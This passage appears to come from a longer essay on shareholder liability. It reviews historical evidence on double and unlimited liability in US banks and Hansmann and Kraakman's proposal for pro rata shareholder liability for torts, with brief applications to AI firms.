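Anderson and colleagues used a smaller sample but compared more similar banks. State banks that joined the Federal Reserve System had to follow the same capital, reserve and branching rules as national banks, but they kept the liability rule of their own state. Anderson and colleagues compared these state banks with national banks in New York, where both kinds had double liability, and in the part of New Jersey in the same Reserve district, where only the national banks did. They excluded New York City, Albany and Buffalo. They followed 302 banks, only 58 of which had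 single liability, every six months from the end of 1925 to the end of 1932.

In the boom years, up to June 1929, banks' cash and equity as shares of total assets showed no statistically significant sign that double liability made banks more cautious. Most of the estimates went slightly the other way, with single-liability banks holding more cash and more equity. The estimates are imprecise but make a large effect unlikely. Even at the edge of the 95 percent confidence interval, single-liability banks would have held only 0.7 percentage points less cash, about a fifth of the usual variation among banks.

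*"Skin in the Game," Depositor Discipline, and Bank Risk Taking* (2018), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, puts this more strongly, concluding that double liability "wasn't successful in mitigating bank risk during the boom". Cash and equity reflect only part of a bank's risk, since a bank can hold plenty of both and still lend to people who will not repay.

Aldunate and colleagues also report results for this area. Their New Jersey state banks, which had single liability, had debts equal to 84.1 percent of assets in 1928, against 86.3 percent in New York, so on paper they were safer. Yet 28.7 percent of them got into trouble in the Depression, compared with 23.7 percent in New York, though a gap of that size in one pair of states could easily be chance. The two studies do not contradict each other about New Jersey, since one found that its state banks did not look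 riskier before the crash and the other found that they did no better afterwards, and perhaps worse.

### The leverage puzzle

Much of the older literature used leverage to measure how much risk banks took, and the results conflict. Mitchener and Richardson found that double liability lowered leverage. They added up the balance sheets of all the state banks in each state for every year from 1910 to 1955, and used national banks in the same state to control for local conditions. In the 1920s a typical bank had about $7 of assets for each dollar of equity. Double liability lowered this by 72 cents, or by 50 cents after controlling for local conditions. Banks with double liability also had more equity relative to their loans, so on average they could lose 20.8 percent of their loans before becoming insolvent, compared with 19.2 percent for banks with single liability.

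These estimates compare each state with itself at other times, so they depend on states that changed their liability rule. Only a handful did so before the Depression. Most repealed double liability in the 1930s, and many tied repeal to deposit insurance or a larger surplus. Insured depositors have little reason to object to leverage, so some of the increase after repeal probably came from insurance. Leverage rose more in states that required insurance. National banks went through a similar change, so they are a useful control, but comparing state banks with them does not fully separate the effects of repeal from those of insurance.

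Other authors found the opposite. According to Anderson and colleagues, Macey and Miller reported that banks with double liability operated with less capital, and Bodenhorn found that early American banks increased their leverage after adopting it. Aldunate and colleagues found no difference between banks under single and double liability in 1928.

Secondary accounts disagree about the findings of one of the main studies, Grossman's *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (2001), which used state-level data from 1892 to 1930. Aldunate and colleagues report that it found double liability was associated with lower leverage, and Anderson and colleagues report that it found an association with more capital and more liquid assets. A passage on the economist Arnold Kling's blog attributes the opposite result to Grossman, along with Macey and Miller. Grossman's abstract concludes that double liability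 reduced risk-taking, which fits the first two accounts better, though it does not mention leverage.

Economic theory does not predict whether double liability should raise or lower leverage, so the conflict is less damaging than it looks. Owners with double liability lose more if the bank fails, which gives them a reason to borrow less. But depositors know they have a claim on the owners' other property, so they will lend to the bank at lower interest rates, which gives the owners a reason to borrow more. A bank with single liability may also hold extra capital to convince depositors that it is sound.

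Suppose two banks each have $100 of assets. One has single liability and $20 of capital. The other has double liability and $10 of capital, all of it paid in at par, so its shareholders can owe another $10. If they pay in full, depositors at either bank lose money only when the assets fall by more than $20, even though the second bank has twice the leverage. But the second bank becomes insolvent after losing $10, rather than $20. If the receiver can collect only half of the assessment, its depositors start to lose money after a fall of $15. Higher leverage under double liability could therefore mean more failures without larger losses for depositors, and it is weak evidence of how carefully the bank chose its loans.

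Stock prices avoid some of these problems, because they reflect what investors think the bank's assets are worth. Esty (1998) studied 84 publicly traded state banks in California, Illinois and Missouri in the early twentieth century. According to Aldunate and colleagues, the value of banks with limited liability fluctuated more, which suggests riskier assets. The states had different liability rules, but with only three states it is hard to rule out other causes. Calomiris and Wilson (2004) found the reverse among about 40 New York City banks between 1929 and 1933, where limited-liability banks had less volatile assets. Depositors were frightened by then, and banks without double liability may have had to move into safer assets to keep their deposits.

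Esty also found that, in four states from 1900 to 1919, fewer new banks opened where liability was stricter. The stricter rule may have kept out reckless founders, or it may have kept out sound banks whose founders did not want the extra risk, and the number of new banks does not show which.

### Ordinary years and crises

The effect of double liability may also have depended on the state of the economy. In Grossman's data, banks in single-liability states failed more often in normal times but less often in crises, particularly in 1930, possibly because the causes of failure differed. In ordinary years a bank usually fails because of its own bad loans, which its owners can avoid making. In a general collapse even careful banks fail, and many shareholders cannot pay an assessment.

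Goodspeed (2019) found almost the opposite pattern in data from before 1863. Banks with single liability were more likely to fail in the Panic of 1837 and slightly less likely to fail in calm years, though the second difference was not statistically significant. Aldunate and colleagues also found that double liability helped in a crisis, and they studied the Depression, the same crisis as in Grossman's result for 1930. They followed individual banks until 1933 and could compare banks of similar size in neighbouring places. Statewide totals for one year are weaker evidence, because the Depression struck different regions at different times and hit small rural banks hardest.

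The few studies from other countries also disagree. Turner (2014) linked limited liability to more bank failures in nineteenth-century Britain, using mainly qualitative evidence. Colvin (2018) found that liability rules made almost no difference to small Dutch banks in the 1920s, but those banks had chosen their own rules.

### Depositors as monitors

Before deposit insurance, depositors who heard that their bank was making bad loans could withdraw their money. The threat of withdrawals gave the owners a reason to be careful. Anderson and colleagues argue that double liability weakened this threat, because depositors who expected compensation from shareholders had less reason to monitor the bank.

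An example with invented numbers shows how their model works. A bank lends out $110, made up of $10 of its owners' money and $100 of deposits. It will owe depositors $120 when the loans come due. Safe loans have a 95 percent chance of bringing in $133.10 and otherwise bring in nothing. Risky loans have an 80 percent chance of bringing in $136.40 and otherwise bring in nothing, so on average they return less than the $110 lent. Under single liability the owners still prefer the risky loans, because they can expect $13.12 from those and only $12.45 from the safe ones. Double liability takes another $10 from the owners if the bank fails. This lowers their expected return to $11.12 on the risky loans and $11.95 on the safe ones, so they choose the safe loans.

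Now suppose depositors can withdraw early and get back exactly what they put in. Under single liability, they do better to withdraw once they are more than 78 percent sure the loans are risky. Under double liability, they would get 10 cents on the dollar even if the bank failed, so they wait until they are 88 percent sure. If receivers could collect only half of the assessment, the threshold would be 83 percent.

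Double liability gives owners more to lose from a failure but makes depositors less likely to withdraw if the owners take risks. In the example, the first effect is enough to make the bank safe. But if the fear of withdrawals had been keeping the owners careful, and the extra $10 was too small to do so by itself, double liability would make the bank riskier. Either way, the model predicts that among equally risky banks, those with double liability should lose fewer deposits when bad news arrives.

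During the Depression, deposits at the single-liability banks in New Jersey shrank by 2.75 percentage points more every six months than would be expected from the comparison with the other banks. This was a large difference, since the median bank in the sample lost 2.79 percent of its deposits every six months. Single-liability banks were also about 8 percentage points more likely to lose deposits overall in any half-year. There was no such gap during the boom.

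### Two readings of the deposit outflows

Depositors left single-liability banks faster than double-liability banks. Anderson and colleagues think this was because depositors at single-liability banks had less protection, which would mean that double liability weakened a useful form of discipline. Aldunate and colleagues think it was because single-liability banks were in worse condition, which would make the outflows further evidence that double liability made banks safer.

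Anderson and colleagues tried to rule out the second explanation by comparing banks with similar cash, equity, size and age. Without these controls or adjustments for county and date, the gap between the groups was only about one percentage point and not statistically significant. With them, it grew to 2.75 points. But the controls do not measure the quality of a bank's loans. In the other study, the single-liability banks also had normal cash and leverage in 1928, and then got into trouble more often. A local depositor might have known which borrowers had stopped paying, even though the balance sheet didn't show it.

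The evidence from interest rates is also inconclusive. In 1925 and 1927, nearly all of the single-liability banks in New Jersey offered a top rate of 4 percent on deposits, while most national banks there offered 2 percent. After controls for cash, equity and other features of the banks, single-liability banks offered 1.63 percentage points more. Anderson and colleagues interpret the difference as compensation to depositors for the lack of double liability. They also note that single-liability banks cut their top rates by less than national banks did between 1929 and 1931, so these banks do not seem to have been driving depositors away on purpose.

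The gap looks too large for double liability alone to explain. In the earlier example of a failed bank, a typical assessment was worth about six cents per dollar of deposits. For that protection to be worth 1.63 cents a year, depositors would have to expect a 27 percent chance of failure every year, and these were boom years. The paper has no deposit rates for New York state banks, so it cannot show whether state banks there also paid more than national banks despite having double liability. Perhaps state banks competed harder for savings. Their lowest rates were almost the same as national banks' lowest rates.

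The causes of failure fit the second reading better. Bad loans contributed much more than withdrawals to the additional closures of single-liability banks, whereas withdrawals should have been the main cause if nervous depositors had brought down otherwise sound banks. Takeovers, which made up most of the difference in distress, also usually took longer to arrange than a bank run would have allowed. In the eight pairs of states, single-liability banks were less safe than double-liability banks, though they should have been about as safe if watchful depositors had made up for the owners' smaller stake.

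The size of the outflows is uncertain. If the New Jersey gap continued for three years, a bank would lose about 15 percent of its deposits. Across the eight pairs of states, surviving single-liability banks lost only about 4.5 percent more than the others over four years, a difference that could easily be due to chance. That figure excludes banks that failed, which may have had larger outflows. An earlier paper by Anderson and Watugala found larger withdrawals from banks with less shareholder liability in the Panic of 1893, so the pattern is not confined to New Jersey, but it has the same two possible explanations.

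Both explanations could be partly true, since depositors with less protection have more reason to react to bad loans. The evidence is stronger that the single-liability banks were in worse condition. Depositors at double-liability banks may still have paid less attention, but the difference was probably too small to cancel the effect of double liability on owners.

### What applies to tort victims

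Tort victims have no deposits to withdraw, so a promise that shareholders will compensate them cannot make them less watchful as creditors. The depositor-monitoring effect therefore mostly disappears. A much weaker version could remain, because a company's lenders might become slightly less careful if they expected shareholders to pay victims who would otherwise compete with the lenders for the company's assets.

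Shareholder liability for torts also lacks the effect on prices, since potential victims do not offer a discount to companies whose shareholders are liable to them. The theory that double liability raised banks' leverage by reassuring depositors therefore gives little reason to expect liability for torts to raise leverage.

The direct effect on owners could apply beyond banks, and the comparison of neighbouring states is the best evidence for it. That comparison measures how banks fared after depositors had reacted to the rule, so if depositors did become less watchful, the effect on owners alone was larger than the measured difference. Aldunate and colleagues suspect that the effect came mainly from managers and directors who held large blocks of stock. If so, it would be weaker at a company whose shareholders have no say in how it is run.

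The 29 percent figure should not be carried over to AI firms. Paid-in capital was about half of the equity in these banks, so double liability raised the owners' maximum loss by about half. That increase was still large compared with the harm from a bank failure. Paid-in capital was roughly 9 percent of the banks' assets, and the average failed national bank had enough assets to cover three-quarters of its debts. Assessments paid in full would have covered a little under half of a shortfall that size. If a $100 billion company caused $1 trillion of harm, as in the earlier example, a second charge equal to the company's value would cover only a ninth of the shortfall.

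## Evidence on managers who were personally exposed

Aldunate and colleagues suspect that double liability worked mainly through managers with large holdings. Comparisons between states cannot confirm this, because states with single liability exempted bank presidents and small investors alike from the extra liability. Testing it requires comparing banks whose managers had different amounts at risk but whose other shareholders had the same amount at risk.

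### Marriage law and bankers' property

Changes in marriage law created such banks in New England. Under the common law, a husband owned his wife's movable property and had a right to the income from her land, so his creditors could take both. Between 1844 and 1862, all six New England states passed married women's property acts, which protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. The acts applied only to new marriages, because the U.S. Constitution forbids states to impair existing contracts. They did not protect property that a husband transferred to his wife.

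Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2018), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, used these acts to compare the presidents of New England's national banks between 1867 and 1880. All of the banks had double liability. Presidents who married before their state's act were exposed: they could lose the whole household's property if the bank failed. Presidents who married after it were shielded, because creditors could not take their wives' property.

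Suppose a bank president and his wife have $100,000, half of it hers, and he has put $40,000 of his half into the bank's shares at par. The bank fails, the shares become worthless, and the receiver demands another $40,000 from him. If he is exposed, meaning the receiver can also reach his wife's property, he pays in full and the household keeps $20,000. If he is shielded, he pays the $10,000 left in his own name, the household keeps his wife's $50,000, and the receiver cannot collect the other $30,000.

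In Koudijs and colleagues' model, a cautious banker who is personally liable does best by investing his own wealth in the bank and taking only as many deposits as he could repay in a bad year. If enough of the household's wealth is shielded, he does better by taking many more deposits and making riskier loans, because the family can live on the wife's property if the bank fails.

Protecting the wife's property made a difference only where she would otherwise have lost it if the bank failed. Shareholdings are known for about 100 of the presidents, who owned an average of 20 percent of their bank's stock, with a median of 12 percent. Koudijs and colleagues estimate that double liability would have endangered the wife's property in 55 percent of cases if wives owned half of the household's wealth.

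One shielded president, Elijah Drew, started the Eleventh Ward Bank in Boston in 1872 and owned about $45,000 of its stock. His wife inherited $250,000 the next year. The bank examiner complained of low reserves, misleading bookkeeping and a large loan that turned out to depend on land speculation in Houston. The borrower defaulted in January 1877, and depositors ran on the bank. The Comptroller claimed $140,000 from Drew, partly for his shares and partly for loans he had guaranteed, but collected nothing. Mrs Drew had promised to support the bank but changed her mind when she learned how much it had lost. Edwin McNeil of Litchfield, Connecticut, was also shielded, and he broke the rules by lending heavily to a local railroad. The railroad did well in the depression, and McNeil went on drawing dividends on his 750 shares.

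### Leverage, bad loans and the depression of the 1870s

To compare presidents more systematically, Koudijs and colleagues traced 546 of the 687 in marriage records and the 1870 census. Shielded presidents were about ten years younger, so the researchers had to separate the effect of the law from that of age. Some versions compare presidents of similar age in the same county who had first married at similar ages. Much of the remaining variation comes from widowers who remarried after the act. They made up 45 percent of the shielded presidents and 11 percent of the exposed ones.

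The ranges below cover five versions of the comparison, with different controls:

| | Average bank | Difference if the president was shielded |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and securities per dollar of capital, 1867–73 | $1.34 | 7 to 10 cents more |
| Loans in arrears, 1870–73 | 3% of loans | None detectable |
| Loans written down, 1870–73 | Under 0.5% of loans | 0.4 to 0.5 points less |
| Loans above the legal limit for one borrower, 1874–80 | 6% of 1873 loans | 3 to 4 points more |
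| Mortgages, 1874–80 | 4% of 1873 loans | 2 to 3 points more |
| Total profit, 1873–78 | 26% of capital | 3 to 5 points less |
| Deposits, 1873–78 | Up 1% | 11 to 13% lower |
| Loans outstanding, 1873–78 | Down 10% | 7 to 11% lower |

The additional leverage came from taking more deposits. The estimate based on changes of president within the same bank was smaller, at 4.5 cents, and less certain, because there were only 142 such changes.

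Banks with shielded presidents had about as many overdue loans as banks with exposed ones but recorded fewer losses on them. The law required banks to write down a loan more than six months overdue unless it was "well secured", which left room for judgement. Writing a loan down usually meant cutting the dividend. A bank could keep paying the dividend by rolling the loan over, but it risked a larger loss later. The 0.4-point gap in write-downs is large relative to the little that the average bank was writing down before the Panic of 1873.

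National banks could not lend against real estate. They also could not lend one person more than a tenth of their paid-in capital, except against commercial paper. Banks could hide breaches by mislabelling loans, and many breaches were discovered only after the Panic. Three banks in Providence, all with shielded presidents, had recorded enormous loans to the textile manufacturer A. & W. Sprague as ordinary commercial paper. Some mortgages were legal, because a bank could take land as extra security for an old loan that had gone bad.

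The average bank made a profit over the depression, so having a shielded president typically meant a lower profit rather than a loss. Large losses at a few banks may explain much of the gap. Three large Rhode Island banks, apparently the same three, wrote down about 80 percent of their loans after Sprague collapsed. If roughly a quarter of the banks had shielded presidents, as the list of presidents suggests, losses of that size at three of them could lower the group's average profit by 2 to 3 percent of capital. The estimate for loans outstanding has the same weakness, but the results for leverage and write-downs do not, since they come from before the Panic.

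Controlling for a bank's leverage in 1873 reduces the later differences in profits, deposits and loans by only 6 to 13 percent. Which loans a bank made and how it responded to the Panic therefore seem to have mattered more than its leverage. This is another reason to distrust leverage as a measure of how carefully a bank was run.

Shielded presidents may have differed from exposed ones in ways unrelated to the law. Koudijs and colleagues treat remarriage as a matter of chance because it generally followed a wife's death, but a widower chose whether to remarry and whom. Several checks make it less likely that such differences explain the results. Weddings did not cluster just after an act took effect. Riskier banks were not significantly more likely to appoint shielded presidents. Controlling for household wealth and the wealth of each spouse's family did not change the estimate for leverage.

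The effects on leverage and on performance in the depression were also largest where the wife's family was rich compared with the husband's, as expected if the protection of her property caused them. The measure of family wealth is rough, though, because it uses the average real estate reported in 1850 by families with the same surname and state of birth.

### Lending to local industry

Presidents with more to lose might also have refused loans that were risky but worthwhile. To test this, Koudijs and colleagues checked whether 912 New England manufacturing firms in the 1870 census used steam power, which required a large initial outlay. Firms were more likely to use steam in counties where banks had more capital. The amount of that capital in banks with shielded presidents made no detectable difference. At the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval, doubling that amount would have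 raised a firm's chance of using steam by only about half a percentage point.

This is some evidence that personal exposure did not deprive industry of credit, but the test is narrow. A firm that had a steam engine in 1870 might have bought it years earlier, when the bank had a different president. A banker willing to finance a steam engine might also have turned down an untried invention. Before the Panic, however, banks with shielded presidents took more risk without lending more in total.

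### Voluntary closures after the Panic of 1893

Managers can also protect themselves by closing a bank while it can still pay its creditors. In *Choosing To Fail*, Anderson, Calomiris and Rhee (2026) studied these voluntary closures during and after the Panic of 1893. They compared California's state banks, whose shareholders had unlimited liability, with national banks, whose shareholders had double liability. To estimate how much each manager stood to lose, they linked the state banks' presidents to census records and took data on national bank stock ownership from examiners' reports.

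Among the California state banks, the usual balance-sheet measures of weakness predicted which banks were forced to close but did not explain which closed voluntarily. Voluntary closures depended on the managers' liability, their personal wealth and local economic risks. Among the national banks, voluntary and forced closures looked more alike, and the managers' exposure mattered less.

An example with invented numbers shows why unlimited liability might have this effect when double liability does not. A bank has $100,000 of assets, $90,000 of deposits and shares with a total par value of $10,000. If it closes now, its shareholders get $10,000. If it carries on, its assets have an equal chance of becoming worth $135,000 or $55,000. That is a bad gamble overall, because the average is only $95,000. But the shareholders' own average depends on the liability rule:

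| Rule | Shareholders get if the bank closes now | Shareholders' average if it carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Single liability | $10,000 | $22,500 |
| Double liability | $10,000 | $17,500 |
| Unlimited liability | $10,000 | $5,000 |

Only unlimited liability makes closing the bank the better choice for the shareholders, and its effect depends on their wealth. If they could pay only $20,000 of the possible $35,000 shortfall, their average payoff from carrying on would rise to $12,500, and they would keep the bank open even under unlimited liability.

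The evidence from 1893 is more open to other explanations than the evidence from marriage law. Presidents chose how much stock to hold, and a cautious president might hold less and close his bank sooner, or hold more because he trusted his own caution. State and national banks were also regulated differently, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the liability rule. Still, the pattern among the California presidents is hard to explain if their personal liability had no influence.

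In slides discussing *CEO Ownership, Risk Management, and Bank Runs at Unlimited Liability Banks*, Indarte summarises a related study of California by Anderson, Choi and Rhee. Bank presidents there held 15 to 18 percent of their bank's stock. A one standard deviation increase in a president's personal liability was associated with a share of unsecured loans that was 13 percentage points lower. This suggests that exposed managers ran their banks differently before closure was in question.

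Early closure protects depositors, but it also removes a lender when credit is already scarce. Anderson, Calomiris and Rhee conclude that extended liability made credit contract more in downturns. In New England, by contrast, banks whose presidents had less at risk cut their lending more. These findings can both be true because the New England banks cut back after losses and withdrawals, whereas managers in California could shrink credit by closing banks that had not yet failed. Unlimited liability was also a much larger threat to bankers than the part of double liability that marriage law protected them from.

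### The count of voluntary liquidations

National banks closed voluntarily in large numbers throughout the period of double liability. Tufts and Tufts report that the Comptroller had granted 14,394 charters by 1937 and that 5,907 of those banks, or 41 percent, had gone into voluntary liquidation, about twice the number that went into receivership. Macey and Miller and the economic historian Eugene White have interpreted the figure as a sign that double liability prevented many failures. Managers often owned much of the stock and knew the bank's condition best, so they had the motive and the information to close it before it failed.

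The count of 5,907 voluntary liquidations does not prove that double liability led banks to close before they became insolvent. A solvent bank might also liquidate because its town was shrinking, its owners preferred a state charter, or another bank had bought its business. The count does not separate these banks from those that were heading for insolvency. Every national bank had double liability, so showing an effect would also require evidence that similar banks with single liability closed voluntarily less often.

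The study of 1893 gives mixed support to the early-closure explanation. If voluntary closures of national banks resembled forced ones, many of the banks that closed voluntarily may have been weak, as the explanation requires. But all 5,907 liquidations were of national banks, where managers' personal exposure mattered less than at California's state banks. Some of these liquidations probably saved depositors from losses, but the number could be far below 5,907.

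### When ownership spreads

Under pro rata liability, a president with 20 percent of the stock pays 20 cents of every dollar the receiver demands. If he sells down to 1 percent, he pays one cent. The total demand is the same, and the new shareholders may be able to pay it, but the person choosing the loans now has much less to lose.

In *Corporate Governance and Risk Management at Unprotected Banks*, Calomiris and Carlson found that national banks in the 1890s aimed for a lower risk of default when their managers owned more stock. Those managers also paid themselves more and borrowed more from their own banks, at the other shareholders' expense. But in studies of the 2008 crisis that Koudijs and colleagues cite, banks whose managers owned more shares did worse. One possible reason is that modern shares have limited liability and modern banks borrow far more, both of which make gambling more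 attractive to a large shareholder.

Small shareholders with double liability had a reason to supervise managers, but in New England they seem to have done little of it. In reports from the 1870s, examiners often complained that directors rarely attended meetings. The president of the Brandon National Bank refused information to shareholders, and the examiner called his board "a myth, almost dummies". When the National Bank of Brattleboro failed in 1880, its receiver warned that failures would continue until stockholders became "more vigilant in looking after their interests". Double liability did not make these boards attentive, though it may have had other effects, such as making shareholders choose their bank more carefully.

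The number of small shareholders grew quickly in the 1920s, and at Citibank it tripled between 1925 and 1929. In *A Contracting-Theory Interpretation of the Origins of Federal Deposit Insurance*, Kane and Wilson (1998) use bank stock prices to argue that the spread of ownership at large banks undermined double liability. It might well have, since receivers had to pursue more people for smaller sums and most of the new owners had no influence over the bank.

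An earlier paper, *The Demise of Double Liability as an Optimal Contract for Large-Bank Stockholders* (Wilson and Kane, 1996), compares stockholders who had limited liability with stockholders who had double liability. It tests whether double liability was a bargain that suited both owners and creditors, and concludes that this theory explains why the rule lasted so long and why it ended in the 1930s. Both papers concern what the rule was worth to investors, so they are only indirect evidence of how managers behaved.

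In *Bank Risk and the Democratization of Stockholding (1910-1934)*, Jaremski (2021) studied small banks in South Dakota, using lists of every shareholder in more than 750 state banks. The average bank had 8.0 shareholders in 1910 and 21.8 in 1934, with most of the increase after 1924. Directors' share of the stock fell from 79.6 to 62.0 percent. Banks that gained shareholders later put more of their assets into loans, kept about the same ratio of capital to assets, and were more likely to close.

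This fits the idea that banks take more risk as ownership spreads, but Jaremski cautions against treating the relationship as causal. The increase in shareholders began as South Dakota emerged from a farm depression that had bankrupted its deposit insurance system. Some banks may have sought new shareholders because they needed capital, and some owners may have sold because they no longer trusted the insurance. In either case, banks with new shareholders would later close more often even if those shareholders had no effect on the bank. Directors also still owned most of the stock in the average bank, so we cannot learn from South Dakota what happens when managers own almost none.

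The liability rule may have influenced who owned the banks. Bodenhorn (2014), in *Extended Liability at Early American Banks*, found that double liability was associated with more concentrated shareholdings in the nineteenth century. If the rule discouraged small investors from buying, it would have left more of the stock, and more of the liability, with the people who ran the banks. By the late 1920s, any such effect was evidently too weak to stop small investors from buying bank stock as the market rose.

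## The argument for pro rata shareholder liability in tort

In 1991, Hansmann and Kraakman proposed that when a company cannot pay its tort damages, each shareholder should owe a part of the shortfall in proportion to his or her stock, with no cap. They were answering the usual defence of limited liability, which is that small investors who hold a few shares in a company run by strangers need its protection. But small investors bought bank stock in the 1920s even though it carried double liability.

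### The standard defence of limited liability

Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, argue that large companies succeed by combining skilled managers with investors' money. Investors who can lose only what they put in do not need to watch the managers closely. They can also buy small stakes in many companies, so that one failure hurts them little. If every stake put all their property at risk, each additional company would increase their risk of ruin, so they would hold only a few. Managers would then turn down risky projects that were worth doing on average.

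Shareholders who could each be held liable for the whole debt would also have to watch each other's finances. Halpern, Trebilcock and Turnbull argued in 1980 that unlimited liability would destroy the market for shares. A share would be worth less to a rich buyer, whom creditors would pursue, than to a poor one, so it would have no single price. Easterbrook and Fischel added that takeovers would become harder. A buyer who wants to replace bad managers is usually richer than the shareholders who sell, and so would take on more liability than they gave up.

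As evidence, Easterbrook and Fischel point out that shareholders of large companies hardly ever bargain away limited liability, even though it is easy to do and owners of small companies often do it by guaranteeing loans personally. This is good evidence about lenders but not about tort victims.

Easterbrook and Fischel concede that limited liability lets companies shift costs onto involuntary creditors, and call this "a real cost". They expect insurance to reduce this cost, because managers cannot spread their careers over many companies and so will pay to avoid bankruptcy. But they admit that insurers exclude very large losses. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make shareholders pay a company's debts. Easterbrook and Fischel defend this when the shareholder is a parent company or when a few owners run the business themselves. Halpern and colleagues went further, according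 to Hansmann and Kraakman, and favoured unlimited liability for small, closely held companies. The defence of limited liability therefore applies mainly to publicly traded companies.

### How limited liability distorts a hazardous business

Hansmann and Kraakman start with a company that has one shareholder, usually a parent company, which is rich enough to pay any damages and cares only about the average outcome. Under limited liability, the shareholder spends too little on precautions and invests in hazardous businesses that cost society more than they are worth, as in the earlier example of the $100 billion firm.

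Limited liability also distorts the size of companies. Suppose a taxi owner has ten cabs worth $50,000 each, and one of them causes $500,000 of injuries. The owner can lose $500,000 if one company owns all ten cabs, but only $50,000 if each cab belongs to a separate company. Companies therefore tend to be too small, while the industry is too big. But a company may grow too large if it has a small chance of causing damages far beyond its value, as in the Bhopal gas disaster, and that chance rises faster than output as the company grows, because its owners bear little of the extra risk.

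Borrowing makes these problems worse. An owner who puts $10 million of equity into a company can lose all of it to tort victims. If the owner instead puts in $2 million and lends the company the other $8 million, secured on its property, only the $2 million is exposed. Closing the company early can protect even that $2 million, because state laws commonly keep shareholders liable for three to five years after a company dissolves, while a toxic product may take 20 years to make people ill.

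Making the shareholder pay whatever the company cannot would remove all these incentives, if the shareholder had the money. Most small companies would probably buy more insurance. In 1990, an underwriter told Hansmann and Kraakman that a third of Aetna's roughly 350,000 ordinary business policies covered only about $300,000 per accident. Some companies would find neither an insurer nor an owner willing to take the risk, and would close. Hansmann and Kraakman count this as a benefit, because these companies survive only by leaving their victims unpaid.

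### Dividing the shortfall

Under pro rata liability, a shareholder who owns a fraction *s* of a company's stock owes *s*(*D* − *A*) when the damages *D* exceed the assets *A* that the company has available to pay them.

Suppose a company with a billion shares and $10 billion of assets causes $30 billion of damage. The shortfall is $20 billion, or $20 a share, so someone with 500 shares owes $10,000. If investors see a 1 percent chance of this and expect to pay in full, the possible assessment lowers each share's value by $0.20 before any accident.

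If the shares are worth $10 each, investors also have a 1 percent chance of losing that $10, an expected loss of $0.10 a share under either rule. Their total expected loss is $0.10 a share under limited liability and $0.30 under pro rata liability, or $100 million and $300 million across the company. A $200 million precaution that removes the risk would be worth buying only under pro rata liability.

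The next table compares three people with 500 shares each and different amounts of other property:

| Other property | Most the shareholder could pay under joint and several liability | Most the shareholder could pay under pro rata liability |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| $1 million | $1 million | $10,000 |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $10,000 |

The same 500 shares are far riskier for the billionaire than for the millionaire under joint and several liability, but equally risky for both under pro rata liability, so both should be willing to pay the same price. Neither has to care how rich the other shareholders are, and a takeover bidder owes no more per share than the people who sell to him. Most of the standard defence of limited liability is therefore an argument against joint and several liability, which Hansmann and Kraakman do not propose for any company. They see some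 merit in it for companies with only a few owners, a view also expressed in a summary from Cambridge Judge Business School, but they prefer a single rule.

The shareholder with $4,000 is an exception because he would go bankrupt before paying his full share, so the stock is worth slightly more to him than to the others. Hansmann and Kraakman expect few shareholders to be in this position, because assessments would rarely exceed even a modest investor's property. They doubt that a catastrophe would cost a public company's shareholders more than about five times the company's value. At that multiple, an investor with 5 percent of a $100,000 portfolio in the company would owe $25,000, on top of losing the $5,000 of stock. An institution with 0.2 percent of its assets in the company would owe 1 percent of its assets. In the earlier example of a $100 billion firm that causes $1 trillion of harm,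 the shortfall is nine times the firm's value, which is above this range, and the same investor would owe $45,000.

Investors could still diversify, most easily through mutual funds, but large blocks of stock would be harder to justify. A bidder who paid $3 billion for 30 percent of the company in the example could owe another $6 billion. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that this would discourage some takeovers and leave managers of risky companies with less supervision, but they think the loss would be small compared with the gain in safety.

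Some investors might avoid shares for fear of unlimited liability. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that people drive cars every day, which also exposes them to unlimited liability, and few buy unusually large insurance policies to cover it. England had almost 1,000 joint stock companies by 1844, some with thousands of shareholders, even though shareholders were jointly and severally liable for all of a company's debts. Shareholders in California had unlimited pro rata liability until 1931.

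*Limited Liability* (Carney 1998) gives a less favourable history. Competition from other states pushed the New England states to adopt limited liability between 1816 and 1847, and one argument for the English reform of 1855 was that the old law had failed to attract investors to new businesses. Both accounts concern liability for all debts in a period when torts large enough to ruin a company were rare. They show that companies can raise money under unlimited liability, but not how much more this would cost under a rule limited to torts.

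### Whether managers would respond

Small shareholders have no say over safety, so the rule has to influence managers in some other way. Hansmann and Kraakman rely mainly on the share price. If shareholders could owe the full damages, investors would want to know more about the company's hazards, and the price would fall when managers took dangerous risks. Managers who own stock or fear a takeover would then have a reason to avoid those risks.

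They also argue that the objection would rule out any liability for the company itself. Suppose a company with $2 billion of assets causes $3 billion of damage. If shareholders should not pay the last $1 billion because they have no control, they should not pay the first $2 billion through the company either.

But managers also care about losing the first $2 billion, because they can lose their jobs over it. The last $1 billion falls only on shareholders. Hansmann and Kraakman acknowledge in a footnote that managers who mainly want their companies to grow might ignore that loss, and say only that most evidence and scholarly opinion go against this view of managers. The banking studies don't settle the question, because although banks were safer under double liability, the effect probably came largely from managers who owned a lot of stock.

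Even if managers ignored the rule completely, it would make capital more expensive for hazardous companies, so there would be fewer of them. This part of the argument assumes only that investors expect to pay damages.

Schley (2020), in *Is Owning Stock an Abnormally Dangerous Activity?*, objects that Hansmann and Kraakman never show that shareholders are best placed to prevent accidents. Directors and officers decide how much money the company keeps available to pay claims, so Schley would make shareholders liable only if they controlled that decision and made it carelessly. The objection is serious for small shareholders but weak for parent companies, because they control their subsidiaries.

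Schley also calls limited liability "a phantom problem", arguing that there are few examples of companies that failed to compensate their victims. Asbestos is a large example, having bankrupted eleven major companies by 1991. By then, the trust for Johns-Manville's victims had spent its $1.7 billion on 25,000 claims, leaving more than 110,000 claims worth an estimated $6 billion. The number of bankruptcies also understates the problem, because victims often settle for what the company can afford.

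### Which shareholders pay

Shares can change hands many times between an injury and a judgment. Suppose a drug company's managers learn in March that one of its products has been killing patients for years and that lawsuits are almost certain. Patients sue in June, and a court rules against the company four years later.

Charging the people who owned shares when the harm occurred would make liability hard to evade. But the harm was spread over years, so the court would have to divide the liability among everyone who held shares in that time, and investors could never be sure they were free of old claims. Charging the people who own shares on the day of judgment would be simple, but by then anyone with property to lose would have sold to someone without any. Charging those who own shares when patients sue would still give well-informed shareholders three months to sell.

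Hansmann and Kraakman would fix liability on the earliest of these dates:

- when victims file their claims
- when management first becomes aware that such claims are highly probable
- when the company dissolves without a successor that has agreed to take on its liabilities

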